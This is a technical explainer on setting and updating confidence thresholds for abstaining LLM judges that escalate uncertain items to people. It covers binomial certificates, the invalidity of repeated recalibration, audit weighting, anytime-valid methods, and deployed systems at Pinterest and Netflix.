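# Updating the thresholds of abstaining AI judges as human labels arrive

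## How an abstaining judge is certified once, and what changes when labels keep arriving

Developers of large language models need more assessments of model output than people can supply, so they often use another model as a judge. The judge receives an item, such as a question with two candidate answers, and returns a verdict on which answer is better. Some verdicts are wrong, including some given with high confidence. An abstaining judge therefore attaches a confidence score to each verdict. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict is accepted without human review. Otherwise, the judge abstains and the item is escalated to a person, who labels it. This arrangement is called selective evaluation.

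The usual promise for such a judge concerns the accepted verdicts only: at least a share 1 − α of them agree with humans. An error, in this setting, is a verdict that differs from the human label, and α is the error rate that the operator will tolerate. Written out, the promise is

P(verdict ≠ human label | confidence ≥ threshold) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the selective risk, which equals the marginal risk divided by the coverage. The marginal risk is the number of accepted errors as a share of all items, including escalated ones, and the coverage is the share of items that the judge decides itself.

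Suppose a judge receives 1,000 items a day. It has high confidence on 600 of them and errs on 2% of those, middling confidence on 250 and errs on 15%, and low confidence on 150 and errs on 35%. The operator tolerates an error rate of α = 5%.

| Bands accepted | Accepted verdicts | Expected errors | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| High and middle | 850 | 49.5 | 5.8% | 4.95% |
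| All | 1,000 | 102 | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Accepting only the high band keeps the selective risk within the 5% limit and leaves 400 items a day for people. Adding the whole middle band raises the selective risk to 5.8%, although the marginal risk stays just under 5% because its denominator includes the 150 escalated items. An operator who confuses the two rates will think this system is safe. If errors fall evenly within the middle band, the best threshold would admit 180 of its 250 items before the selective risk reached 5%, saving 180 human reviews a day compared with accepting only the high band. But the operator doesn't know the error rates in advance and has to estimate them from human labels.

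### The one-time certificate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; ICLR 2025) showed how to choose a threshold so that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The procedure starts from a calibration set of human-labelled items drawn at random from the population that the judge will later face. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score on every item, however low the score.

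The operator then tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest (0.999, say) and moving down. At each candidate, the judge would have accepted n calibration items and been wrong on k of them. The raw ratio k/n underestimates the true error rate about half the time, so the operator instead uses an exact binomial upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n draws is at least δ. If the bound is no higher than α, the candidate passes and the operator tests the next one. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed.

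Suppose the operator of the three-band judge labels 500 random items and errors occur in exactly the expected proportions. The high band contributes 300 items with 6 errors, and with δ = 10% the upper bound on selective risk is about 3.5%, which passes the 5% limit. Adding the whole middle band gives 425 items with about 25 errors, and the bound rises to about 7.6%, which fails. On a fine grid of thresholds, testing would stop after roughly 40 of the 125 labeled middle-band items, although the true selective risk would stay within 5% up to 90 of them. This gap arises because the bound allows for sampling error in the 500 labels, and it would shrink with more labels.

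Testing candidate thresholds in a fixed order makes it valid to apply the bound to a threshold chosen from the data. Jung and colleagues prove the bound for a single threshold named in advance, then substitute the selected one. To select any unsafe threshold, the procedure must pass the first candidate in the sequence whose true selective risk exceeds α, and it does so with probability at most δ. The procedure therefore needs no correction for the number of candidates. The older Bonferroni correction divides δ among all the candidates, which makes each test very strict when the list is long.

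This argument does not require agreement with humans to rise steadily with confidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which extends the method to choices among more than two answers, treats such a rise as a requirement of valid calibration. When a finite list of candidate thresholds is tested in a fixed order, however, the lack of a steady rise can reduce coverage but does not affect validity. If a strict threshold has a high error rate, the procedure stops early and the judge abstains too often. The procedure also fails at the first test if almost no calibration items reach the starting threshold, because with α = 5% and δ = 10%, even a threshold with no errors needs 45 accepted items to pass.

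The experiments support the theory. On TL;DR, a set of summaries with human preferences, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement, used 500 calibration labels with δ = 10%, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The procedure met the target in 90.8% of runs, at 55.7% coverage. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the raw error ratio gave similar coverage, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. These results come from a cascade of three models, in which a cheaper judge passes items on which its confidence is too low to a stronger one before anything reaches a person. Each stage receives a third of δ and is calibrated on the items that earlier stages declined.

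The guarantee assumes that calibration items and future items are drawn independently from the same distribution. In one test, the team calibrated on answers from some chatbots and evaluated answers from others, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. This result is reassuring about mild shifts, but the theorem does not cover them.

Freezing a threshold after one careful calibration is still normal practice. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) froze an inexpensive judge's threshold before evaluation and sent the items it was unsure about to GPT-6 instead of to people. With about 100 local labels, choosing the threshold by a lower confidence bound instead of a point estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

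### A promise on average

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for higher coverage. Each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds α to a total, each accepted error subtracts 1 − α, and the operator takes the loosest threshold at which the total is at least 1. On the calibration set above, this rule accepts about 80 of the 125 middle-band items, twice as many as the exact binomial bound.

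The stated guarantee is that the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of acceptances is at most α, provided that calibration and test items are exchangeable (their order carries no information). Both expectations average over random draws of the calibration set and the new item. The guarantee has no δ to bound the chance that a particular calibration misses the target, yet an operator calibrates once and must use the resulting threshold. When Badshah and colleagues applied SCOPE with a 10% target to a specialised judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, the error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Some of that spread is noise in the test half, but many individual calibrations must have left the judge above 10%.

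The reason for the gain in coverage is less clear. On MT-Bench with the same target, SCOPE accepted 25 to 54% of items, depending on the judge model, compared with 17 to 23% for Trust or Escalate. But the confidence scores also differed. The Trust or Escalate runs used a score with only three possible values, which leaves very few thresholds to choose from.

SCOPE's proof is also in doubt. SCOPE takes its rule, and a key step of its argument, from *LEC* (2025), a method for question answering. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact counterexample to LEC's rule. With 25 calibration items and a 20% target, the error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%. As the threshold loosens, each newly admitted correct answer improves the budget and each newly admitted error worsens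 it, so the loosest threshold that balances may do so only because of luck in the calibration set. For the same reason, Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, claim control only in the limit of large calibration sets. Wang and colleagues do not discuss SCOPE, but the shared rule and proof step make it very likely that SCOPE's finite-sample theorem needs the same repair. The overshoot in the counterexample is under one percentage point, and SCOPE's measured averages are at or below target, so the problem affects the formal guarantee more than the error rate in practice.

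A change in the items does far more harm. Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench, where the judges did well, then applied the threshold to the harder Chatbot Arena comparisons. The error rate reached 20%, twice the 10% target.

### Why rerunning the certificate breaks it

Once the judge is in service, human labels keep arriving because people label every escalated item. The operator can use them to tighten the bound, which allows a looser threshold, and to set a new threshold if the judge or the stream of items has changed since calibration. But the 1 − δ guarantee no longer holds if the operator simply adds each day's labels to the calibration set and reruns the procedure every night. It fails for several separate reasons, which can all apply at once.

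One change is that the operator tests the threshold repeatedly. A single test with δ = 10% gives an undeserved pass at most one time in ten. Suppose a candidate threshold has a true error rate just above the 5% limit, and the operator tests it nightly on that day's labels alone. Over thirty nights, the probability of at least one undeserved pass can approach 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the operator pools all labels to date, successive tests share data and the probability grows more slowly, but it still grows. An upper bound recomputed forever at a constant δ will, with probability one, eventually fall below the true error rate. Repeating z-tests for drift raises the probability of a false alarm in the same way.

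Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the certificate valid only if the operator chose the order before seeing the labels. An operator who starts tonight's sequence at the threshold that passed yesterday, on mostly the same labels, breaks this condition because the order now depends on those labels. The same problem also arises without updating. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a judge with two thresholds, one for verdicts from memory and one for verdicts after a web search. They prove the binomial bound for a fixed pair, but the pair in use is the one that maximises coverage in a search over all pairs of observed scores. They therefore also report a variant with a Bonferroni correction, which tests every pair at δ/250,000 when each mode has 500 distinct scores.

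The most damaging problem is how the new labels are selected. The binomial bound needs a random sample of the items that a threshold would accept, but the new labels come only from items that the current threshold rejected. If the three-band judge accepts the high band, and one day's 400 escalated labels are added to the original 500, the pool holds 300 high-band items, 375 from the middle and 225 from the low band. The apparent selective risk of accepting the high and middle bands together is then 9.2%, although the true figure is still 5.8%. The high band has received no new labels, so if the judge's error rate there rose from 2% to 8%, the accepted verdicts would exceed the promised risk every day while the pooled estimate for that band stayed at 2%.

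If the threshold is too strict, people keep labelling items just below it, and their labels will eventually show that the judge could have handled them. If a lucky streak makes the threshold too loose, the newly accepted items stop receiving labels, including those that would have corrected the mistake. Any sound updating method has to account for the fact that the threshold determines which items get labelled.

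### Which labels come back

The difficulty of the problem depends on which items get labelled. The easiest case is when every item gets a human label, whether or not the judge's verdict is accepted. This happens during a trial period in which people duplicate the judge's work, or when the truth emerges by itself a little later. Selection is then not a problem, because the threshold affects which verdicts the operator accepts but not which labels the operator sees. Repeated looks at the data are still a problem.

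With escalated-only labels, humans never label accepted verdicts. An abstaining judge produces this pattern by default, and it requires no labeling beyond the escalated items. Labels from below the threshold can support a statement about accepted verdicts only with an assumption that connects the two regions, such as that the error rate never rises with confidence. Without such an assumption, the 22.5% error rate among the 400 escalated items in the example is compatible with almost any error rate in the high band.

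The third pattern adds audits to the escalated labels. An audit is a human label on an accepted verdict that was selected at random with a known probability. If the operator audits 5% of the high band, people label 30 more items a day, and these contain 0.6 errors on average. This gives little information per day, but it covers accepted verdicts, which the escalated labels do not.

Inverse probability weighting turns such a mixture of labels into a fair estimate. The operator divides each observed loss by the probability that it was observed and counts every unobserved loss as zero. An error found in a 5% audit therefore counts as 20 errors, because the audit misses 19 errors on average for each one it finds. An error on an escalated item counts once, because a person is certain to label it. The average is unbiased whatever the judge's error rate, as long as every item whose loss matters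 had some chance of being labeled. However, the estimate is noisy. In the high band, the daily estimate averages the correct 12 errors, but its standard deviation is about 15, and on most days it is zero. The audit probability may depend on the confidence score and on everything that happened earlier, but both it and the threshold must be predictable, meaning fixed from past data before anyone sees the current label.

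### What an updating rule can promise

Methods that update the threshold also differ in what they guarantee, even when the guarantees sound similar. A long-run average guarantee means that the error rate averages α over a long enough period. It can hold with almost no assumptions about the data, even if an adversary chooses the items, but it allows long periods with high error rates. For example, if the three-band judge accepted everything every fourth day and only the high band on the other days, its error rate among accepted verdicts would average 4.9%, within the target, but would be 10.2% on the days it accepted everything.

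An anytime-valid guarantee is much stronger because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator may look at the results, stop or change the threshold at any moment. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) includes a certificate of this type for systems that abstain. It divides an upper bound on the rate of accepted errors per item by a lower bound on coverage, both valid at all times, to get an upper bound on the selective risk. Anytime-valid guarantees usually rely on assumptions about how the items arrive or on labels drawn at random.

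The operator assigns a cost to an error and to a human review. Regret is the amount by which the method's total cost exceeds that of the best threshold, chosen with hindsight or full knowledge, and the method guarantees that this excess is small. Low regret does not imply any particular error rate. If an error costs as much as five reviews, accepting a middle-band item costs 0.75 reviews on average and escalating it costs one. The cheapest policy therefore accepts the band, and its error rate is 5.8%, above the operator's α. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, accepting the item costs 1.5 reviews on average, so escalating it is cheaper.

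### Evidence that survives repeated looks

Anytime-valid methods replace the binomial test with an e-process, a running nonnegative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that a given threshold has a selective risk above α. If it is true, the e-process by definition has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning under any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. The e-process is like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. The gambler gains a little when an accepted verdict is correct and loses a lot when it is wrong.

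Ville's inequality states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This level is 10 for δ = 10% and 20 for δ = 5%. Because the bound holds over all checks together, the operator can check after each label and declare the threshold safe the first time the wealth reaches 1/δ, with no correction for the repeated checks.

A confidence sequence gives the same protection to an estimate. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at one sample size fixed in advance. One way to build a confidence sequence is to run an e-process against every possible value of the error rate and, at each moment, keep the values whose process has not yet reached 1/δ. With the same number of labels, the resulting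 interval is usually wider than the one-time interval, so an operator who checks every night will at first send more items to people than one who calibrates only once.

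## Two production systems that recalibrate from reviews and audits

In August 2026, teams at Pinterest and Netflix each described a judge that they run on live traffic and maintain with new human labels. Both teams gather labels over a week or a month, estimate the judge's errors, and have people decide whether a changed version goes live. Neither team uses e-processes or confidence sequences.

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system in which a vision-language model receives a posted image with its text and estimates whether the item is low-quality. PinSieve is a judge only in a broad sense, because it evaluates user content rather than model outputs, but its threshold, too, determines which items people look at.

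### What PinSieve passes and what it records

Cheaper models and rules settle the easy items first, and PinSieve handles only the uncertain ones that remain. Its score is the probability of a "yes, low-quality" answer relative to a "no". An item that scores below the threshold passes without review, and every other item goes to a person, so the model never rejects anything on its own. A low score therefore counts as high confidence, and an error is a passed item that a person would have labelled low-quality.

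People review escalated items by default, but they see passed items mainly through random audits. PinSieve logs how each label came about. It records the model version, score, threshold, route and time period for each decision. The operator can use the stored score to work out how another threshold would have routed the same item. The version matters because retraining can shift the scale, so a score of 0.3 can mean different things from one month's model to the next. PinSieve also records the human outcome, the label's source (escalation or audit) and the audit probability. Finally, it stores short summaries of the item's context and tags for choosing training examples, such as the score band.

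The audit probability is the hardest of these to reconstruct later. Suppose the operator audits 10% of the passed items just below the threshold and 1% of those far below it. Each low-quality item found near the threshold represents 10 such items, and each one found far below represents 100. If the operator had logged only that an item was audited, they would have to apply one average rate to both groups and would undercount the model's most confident mistakes. Without any audits, errors among passed items can provably go undetected.

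### Estimating the miss rate

PinSieve's operators choose the threshold to meet a target for the miss rate, the share of all low-quality items that the model passes. They estimate it by inverse probability weighting:

miss rate = (Σ wᵢ over labelled low-quality items that passed) ÷ (Σ wᵢ over all labelled low-quality items), with wᵢ = 1/qᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the audit probability for a passed item and 1 for an escalated item that is certain to get a review.

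Suppose the grey zone holds 1,000 items a day, of which 100 are low-quality. The model passes 420 items, including 13 low-quality ones, and people audit 5% of what passes. On average, they find 0.65 of those 13 a day, along with the 87 low-quality items that the model escalated. Without weights, the miss rate would appear as 0.65/87.65, or 0.7%. With weights, the estimate centres on the correct 13%.

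The miss rate differs from the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted verdicts and in the example is 13/420, or 3.1%. Gao and colleagues report a miss rate of 13.18% with 41.99% of items passed. Those figures imply a selective risk of 1.6% if 5% of grey-zone items are low-quality, and 6.3% if 20% are. An operator therefore can't use a limit on the miss rate to bound the selective risk without also knowing how common low-quality items are.

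Two departures from the ideal formula bias the estimate in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues clip extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it downwards. If the operator in the example capped weights at 10 instead of using the full 20, the estimated miss rate would fall from 13% to about 7%. Gao and colleagues also report unweighted figures as a secondary check, but these underestimate the miss rate even more. People usually label escalated items, but any missing labels can bias the estimate upwards. If reviewers skipped a tenth of these items at random and the rest still counted once each, the denominator would shrink and the estimate would rise to 14.2%.

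Noise matters more than either bias when audits find few misses. Over 30 days, the example yields about 20 audited misses, and random variation alone would typically move the monthly estimate between 10.4% and 15.4%. PinSieve's published miss rate has no interval. Another Pinterest team, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), reports a 95% interval for the same kind of weighted estimate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy, and they publish the interval with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each label. If 99 labels have weight 1 and one has weight 100, together they count as about four equally weighted labels.

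Incentives also affect the size of the audit. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that in content moderation, the organisation being measured usually sets the sample size, and a smaller audit widens the interval and suppresses findings. The paper proposes that outsiders fix such parameters in advance.

### Live results and offline results

Pinterest ran PinSieve alongside the previous module for three weeks without acting on PinSieve's output, then put it into production. The share of grey-zone items that passed without review rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, and the estimated miss rate fell slightly, to 13.18%. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, normalised operating cost fell by 16.2%, and the final signal arrived on the same day instead of the next. These gains come from putting a better model in the grey zone, so they are not evidence that updating the model or its threshold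 from feedback works.

In an offline test before deployment, the best training recipe passed 46.90% of items with a miss rate of 8.71%, at a threshold chosen to keep misses below 10%. Audits indicated a live miss rate about 50% higher than in the test. This gap does not prove drift, because the target miss rate and the traffic may have differed between the test and deployment, but the offline figure would have been too low as a forecast of the live rate.

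The evidence on updating comes from a simulation over six consecutive months of production data. Each month, the system selected 50,000 labelled examples, retrained the previous month's model on them and tested the result on the following month's data. Gao and colleagues compared their selection method, DC-Replay, with random replay, which draws a representative random sample from past labels.

| Refresh method | Miss rate, 30% passed | Miss rate, 40% passed | Miss rate, 50% passed |
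|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 13.00% | 17.06% | 21.69% |
| Random replay | 8.59% | 13.03% | 17.73% |
| DC-Replay | 5.95% | 9.54% | 13.29% |

With half the items passed, random replay reduced misses by about four percentage points, and DC-Replay reduced them by another four and a half. The 13.29% here is close to the 13.18% in production only by coincidence, since the two figures come from different tests at different pass rates. The averages cover only six months of one content signal, and Gao and colleagues give no intervals for them.

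### Guarded retraining and frozen thresholds

DC-Replay mixes representative examples with recent ones and with ones on which the model was uncertain. The targeted examples help the model with boundary cases and new traffic, but too many of them would teach it a false picture of what it will meet. A batch must therefore satisfy two guardrails:

|π(batch) − π(traffic)| ≤ δ_π and JS(score bands in batch, reference score bands) ≤ δ_JS.

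π is the share of low-quality items, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match. The two limits δ_π and δ_JS are tolerances, not failure probabilities. If a batch breaks either limit, the system raises the representative share and shrinks the targeted ones in proportion until the batch complies.

In a stress test on the last month, retraining without guardrails on the examples the model had got wrong led to a miss rate of 71.92% when half the items were passed. Passing half the items at random would have missed 50%, and random replay missed 15.56% in the same month. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting on labels distorted by selection. The guardrails address that distortion, but they constrain only the training data, so a batch can satisfy both guardrails and still produce a model whose miss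 rate exceeds the target.

After each refresh, the operator chooses a threshold on the current month's data and freezes it for the next month. The threshold is then predictable, meaning it depends only on earlier data, so the next month's labels test it fairly. But if the scores shift, a threshold that passes half of this month's items may pass more or fewer the next month, and the operator doesn't correct it until that month ends.

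*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists a similar routine among common production policies. In its study of loan data, the periodic policy refits the scores on each window's labels and applies the result to the next window. The routine is less safe when the labels come mostly from escalations. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares several ways of updating decision models under drift, notes that a threshold reset on the most recent labels rests on too many hard items. In one of its drift tests, even the best method left 37% of the windows after the change below the promised level. PinSieve's audit weights correct the mix of items but cannot provide labels from future months.

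### Netflix's acceptance band

The Netflix judge does evaluate model output. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes short explanations of why a title resembles one the member has watched. Three tuned judges, one for each mandatory criterion, pass or fail every explanation. A failed explanation goes back to the generator with the judge's reason, and the pipeline drops it if it still fails after three retries. The judge never abstains, and its adjustable part is the text of its rubric instead of a numerical threshold, but the case is relevant here because of how Netflix decides when the judge needs recalibrating.

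Every week, at least three people label each explanation in a sample of about 300, and the majority label counts as the truth. Netflix stratifies the sample by outcome (served at once, served after revision, or dropped) and oversamples new titles, where drift is most likely. Because the sample includes served explanations, the raters see the judge's mistaken approvals as well as its mistaken rejections. But the weekly check compares scores on the sample without inverse probability weights, so it cannot estimate the share of bad explanations among those members see.

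Netflix scores the judge on three measures. Specificity is the share of bad explanations that it rejects, so one minus specificity is the counterpart of PinSieve's miss rate. Recall is the share of good explanations that it passes, and reasoning agreement is the share of bad explanations that it rejects for the same reason as the human raters. On each measure M, the judge must satisfy

M(judge) ≥ mean of M(raters) − 2 × standard deviation of M(raters).

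Netflix applies the rule to the whole sample and again to new titles alone. If a judge falls below the band on any measure, the system sends an alert and a language model rewrites the judge's rubric. The model works from cases where the judge and the raters gave different verdicts, or rejected the same explanation for different reasons. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one for rollback.

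During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the judge stayed within the band every week, so the retuning never ran on live traffic. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more unfamiliar titles and had 0.3% more sessions that ended in a successful play than members who saw none. Those results support showing explanations but do not measure the judge's accuracy, and the test gives little evidence of how retuning would perform after a real shift.

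### When people disagree

The band widens when raters disagree. If three raters have specificities of 95%, 92% and 89%, the mean is 92%, the standard deviation is 3 points, and the judge must reach 86%. In a harder week with scores of 95%, 80% and 65%, the requirement falls to 50%, and a judge that lets half the bad explanations through raises no alert. Kong and colleagues intend this because they don't want to penalise the judge for items that people also find hard. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) supports their premise. It found that a judge's agreement with the winning human label rose and fell with the agreement among five annotators. But members also see the bad explanations that get through in a hard week, and the band doesn't limit how many there are, only how far the judge can fall below the human raters.

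In one respect, the comparison is stricter on the judge than it looks, because each rater's own vote helps form the majority label. If three raters and the judge all err independently on 10% of items, each rater differs from the majority on 9% of items and the judge on about 12%. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, avoid this by scoring each person against the median of the remaining raters. In their data on disputed ratings of how well commit messages explain a code change, GPT-4 appeared to lead people by 0.24 on a scale of agreement, but the lead shrank to a non-significant 0.06 once they held the human raters to a comparable standard. Their method needs at least four raters to work well, and Netflix guarantees only three.

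Three people also give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of three validators per study and considers that too few for stable reliability estimates. It recommends fixed alerts instead, such as a formal review when people override more than 15% of the judge's outputs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) handles disagreement in the opposite way to Netflix. When the other annotators are inconsistent, there is rarely enough evidence for its test to approve the judge. This is safer for an abstaining judge because doubt about the labels leads to more human review.

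Disagreement also limits what recalibration can achieve. Suppose the judge errs on 2% of accepted yes-or-no verdicts and the human labels are independently wrong on 5%. The measured error rate is then 6.8%, and it would still be 5% if the judge were perfect. An operator with a 4% limit would keep tightening the threshold without ever getting the measured error rate below the limit. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that corrections fitted to human scores held up on metrics where annotators were consistent but failed where the human scores shifted.

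### No stated probability

Neither company states a probability that its error limit holds while the judge or its threshold changes. PinSieve's target guides the choice of threshold, and its published miss rate is an estimate of past performance. Netflix's two standard deviations describe the spread among a few raters, so they do not form a 95% confidence interval, and they omit the sampling error in the judge's own score. If 60 of the 300 explanations are bad, a measured specificity of 90% has a standard error of about four points, regardless of how much the raters vary.

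PinSieve comes closer to meeting the requirements for a guarantee, because its operators log audit probabilities and fix each threshold before the month begins. They could compute an upper confidence bound every month and divide δ among the months. In the example with 20 audited misses, the bound at δ = 10% would be about 16% for a single month, or roughly 19% if it had to hold for all 12 months of a year. Each bound would apply only to the month just past, and to extend it to the next month, the operators would have to assume a limit on how much the traffic can change.

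### Why updates come in batches

Periodic updates are popular for practical reasons. A rollback needs an earlier, tested version, and a threshold that moved after every label would leave none. Reviewing an update also takes time. PinSieve requires a candidate model to improve on unseen data and then pass a shadow test, in which it scores live items without acting on them, before promotion. Refitting also costs money. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes a system that refits only when its labels have doubled since the last refit, so growth from 500 to 64,000 labels takes seven refits. That schedule suits a stable stream, but under drift the gaps between refits grow while the old data become outdated.

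Noisy labels are perhaps the best reason to wait. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of judges at Meta that had been in production for over a year before anyone checked it against audited labels. On failures of the agent's own capability, the share of real defects the panel flagged minus its false-alarm rate was −0.022, no better than guessing. Repeated audits and revisions raised the figure to 0.550. Reviewers traced each disagreement to a wrong label, an unclear guideline or a faulty judge, and they sometimes corrected the expert labels. An automatic rule that treated every disagreement as the judge's error would have fitted the judge to the raters' mistakes. At Netflix, the weekly reviews also turned up explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, the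 writing experts revise the guidelines, which changes what counts as an error and can make older labels obsolete.

Scheduled updates can come too late when the stream changes suddenly. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) shifted the distribution of human scores after item 214 of a 500-item stream, but the next scheduled update of the judge's prompt came at item 265. Between the shift and that update, on one type of stream, a GPT-based judge with a regularly rewritten rubric had a median error 12% higher than the same judge with its original prompt, so the earlier updates had made it less accurate for this period. Triggering updates from recent errors instead of on a schedule reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 on a five-point scale. The trigger used an immediate, clean human score for every item, but Kleinkop and colleagues expect feedback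 in deployment to be late, sparse and open to dispute.

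## Learning a deferral rule from escalated items alone

PinSieve's audits and Netflix's weekly samples both require people to review verdicts that the judge has already accepted. An operator who skips these checks still gets labels, because people review every escalated item. But those labels are a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on accepted verdicts. When the three-band judge accepts only the high band, its error rate is 22.5% on the escalated items and 2% on the accepted verdicts.

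The judge starts out within the 5% error limit on the 600 items that it decides itself. But suppose the operator mistakes 22.5% for the judge's overall error rate and raises the threshold until half of the high band also goes to people. They now label 700 items a day and find 96 errors, or 13.7%. That is still above the limit, so the operator raises the threshold again. This continues until people review everything, and even then the measured rate is 10.2%.

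A more careful operator keeps a separate estimate for each band. This prevents the spiral, but the high band's estimate then depends entirely on old labels.

### Two worlds with the same labels

No method that uses only the escalated labels can solve this problem. Suppose the high band's error rate stays at 2% in one possible world and jumps to 8% one morning in another. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including the mix of items, their scores, and the judge's error rates in the other two bands. The escalated labels therefore can't distinguish the two worlds. The original calibration set can't either, because the worlds were identical until that morning.

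Let q be the probability that a given updating procedure accepts the whole high band for the next month. While it does so, the operator's records follow the same distribution in both worlds, so q is the same in both. In the second world, accepting the band means a month with an 8% error rate, so a procedure that guarantees an error rate of at most 5% with probability 1 − δ must have q ≤ δ. In the first world, it must then send some high-band items to people with probability at least 1 − δ, although nothing is wrong there. A valid procedure therefore has to get labels for some of the items it would otherwise accept, unless its designer excludes the second world by assumption.

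People can quickly tell the two worlds apart by auditing the high band. If they check 5% of it, they find about 4 errors a week in the first world and 17 in the second.

If the error rate never rises with confidence, the high band's rate is at most the middle band's 15%, which allows both 2% and 8%. To certify a 5% limit this way, the operator would have to set the threshold so high that even the best escalated items had an error rate of 5% or less, and people would review items that the judge could have handled. An assumption about time can be more useful. If the high band's error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, a rate measured at 2% will stay below 5% for almost 30 days, after which the operator needs new labels.

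Lenders face the same problem in reverse, since they learn whether a borrower repays only if they grant the loan. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that labels gathered under a fixed threshold are not enough to improve either the model or the decisions, and recommended randomised decisions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, where a model has one parameter between 0 and some maximum B. With labels for the whole population, the best value is 0. Once the lender deploys any positive value, labels come from only a tenth of the population, and retraining on them gives B. Drift does not cause this failure, because the population never changes.

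Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against the worst case for the missing labels. The operator gives a range for the probability of each unseen label, which is 0 to 1 if nothing is known, and narrows it by assuming a limit on how much these probabilities can shift. An exact estimate requires stronger conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one if labels are missing at random given the recorded features and every kind of item has some chance of being labeled. A fixed threshold violates the second condition because accepted items are never labeled.

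### Pessimism about each confidence level

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents KL-PBD, an algorithm that assumes the accuracy at each confidence level is unknown but never changes. The language model in their system answers questions instead of judging answers, but the decision is still whether to accept its output or escalate it to an expert.

In the experiments, the model generates 20 answers to each question and returns the most common one. The confidence level is the number of answers that agree with the returned one, which gives 21 levels, counting the case where no answer could be extracted. An escalated question joins a queue, and its label becomes available only after an expert reviews it. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right.

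Each accepted error costs c_e, each review costs c_exp, and each waiting item adds a small cost per round. If the accuracy h_j of level j were known, the best policy would escalate whenever

c_e(1 − h_j) > M_t(b).

The left side is the expected cost of accepting the answer. The right side is the marginal cost of escalating it when b items are already waiting, which is the cost of the review plus the extra cost of a longer queue in later rounds. The algorithm computes M by working backwards from a known final round T. Because M rises with the queue, the policy accepts less accurate answers when the experts are busy. The policy doesn't require accuracy to rise with confidence, so it may escalate answers at one confidence level while accepting answers at a lower one.

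KL-PBD replaces the unknown h_j with a lower confidence bound. If n reviewed answers at that level have an observed accuracy ĥ, the bound is the smallest value q ≤ ĥ for which

n · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where kl(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how hard it is to mistake accuracy b for accuracy a. With no labels, the bound is zero. A new level therefore looks worthless, and the algorithm escalates its items as long as an error costs more than M. As labels accumulate, the bound rises towards the true accuracy.

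For the three-band judge, suppose reviews are instant and an error counts as much as 20 reviews, so escalation is worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeds 5%. Over 100 days, or 100,000 items, KL-PBD would label about 1,150 high-band items over two days before accepting the band. The middle and low bands would correctly go to people throughout. Even a band with no errors would need 273 labels. The one-time certificate needed only 45, but it tested once at δ = 10%, whereas this bound must remain valid under checks over the whole 100 days. The unnecessary reviews in the high band would add a loss equivalent to about 690 reviews, after subtracting the errors they prevent.

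### How one lucky label becomes permanent

A simpler algorithm would use the observed accuracy ĥ directly, as a plug-in estimate. New labels correct ĥ if it is too low, but if it is too high, the judge doesn't escalate the items whose labels would correct it. A threshold that is too loose causes the same problem.

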